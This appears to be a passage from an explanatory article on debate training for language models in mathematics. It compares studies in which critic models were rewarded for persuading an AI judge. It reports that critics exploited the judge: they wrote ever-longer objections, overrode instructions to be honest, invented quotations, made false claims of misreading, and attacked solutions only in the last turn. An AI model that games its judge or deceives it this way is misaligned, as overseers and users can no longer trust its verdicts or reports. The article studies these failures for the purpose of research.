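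Two other ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions and asking which was better sped up the hacking, and asking the model to write short numbered steps lowered its accuracy.

### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic can hack the judge too. It gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. The proposer is right about three quarters of the time, so in most cases the critic can win only by misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to be honest and confirm correct solutions. These critics often conceded early in training, but the reward overrode the instruction and they hardly ever conceded later.

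In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long texts. The researchers then penalized critiques that exceeded 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, which stopped the critic from dominating. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in a similar way.

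The 150-word limit can let a wrong solution win, because a critic that has found a subtle error may need more space to explain it. The limit also doesn't make critics honest. Many of their objections were about real gaps in a solution, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real.

When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, critics behaved worse, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Letting the proposer reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge. The proposer also argued poorly, relying on capital letters and accusations, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics after hearing both sides.

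Wells and colleagues (2026) saw much more judge hacking in a similar experiment. Their proposers also became more accurate at mathematics, but their critics learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they had flaws. Some critics first agreed that a solution looked right, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

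Solutions can keep improving while the judge gets worse, as they did here, if the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose that harsh critics reduce the judge's acceptance of right solutions from 90% to 30% and of wrong ones from 60% to 10%. If half the solutions are right, the share of correct verdicts falls from 65% to 60%. But the judge is still 20 points more likely to accept a right solution than a wrong one, down from 30, so the proposer still has an incentive to be right, though a weaker one. A developer who wants only a better proposer might accept this, but a user who relied on the verdicts would reject most of the right solutions.

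Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to the problems each used. Wells's model could already solve most of its problems, so the researchers had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The word limits may be just as important. To find out, someone would have to test harder problems without a word limit and easier ones with one.

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics with the true answers, to see what was holding them back. A critic trained only to say whether a solution was right learned to do so reasonably well, but one trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict improved slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to give a clear signal or too resistant to changing its verdict. Elasky's untrained critics had helped only when the judge checked what they said, so better critics alone may not be enough.

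### From marking answers to grading reasons

In all of these mathematics experiments, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct, even if the argument for it is bad. Kenton and colleagues' proposer still took shortcuts late in debate training, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that its reasons became sounder. Kirchner's and Kim's provers also received rewards for correct answers, not for valid steps.

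Grading the argument instead of the final answer would make the judge's work easier in one way, because one broken step could be enough to reject the argument. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, when a critic exposes a false step, the judge still doesn't know whether the final answer is wrong, and may have to solve the problem itself. But grading the argument would also help a dishonest critic. Ren and colleagues' step-by-step judge faulted more than half of the clean solutions, often for harmless slips. A critic rewarded for every such slip could win against good arguments most of the time.

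To prevent this, the judge has to decide which flaws matter, which is unusually easy in mathematics. The judge could solve two thirds of the problems itself, and the critic's quibbles rarely won a majority of its votes. In the Mill Road case, a critic can truthfully say that the evidence comes from one street in one year, that nobody asked the bus company, and that the two towns have different weather. The first objection is serious and the third is almost irrelevant. A councillor who can't tell them apart can't check by calculating, and a critic trained on her verdicts would learn which of her worries to exploit.

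Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones when a question has no objective answer. They consider the most important open question to be whether the benefits of debate training carry over to such tasks. To test this, experts would have to grade random samples of the arguments the judge accepts and rejects, taken at several points during training. If the judge accepts a growing share of the unsound arguments but no more of the sound ones, the model is exploiting the judge's weaknesses. At 15 minutes per argument, each sample of 100 would take 25 hours of expert time. The results would be only as reliable as the experts' ability to spot flaws in arguments that had convinced the judge.
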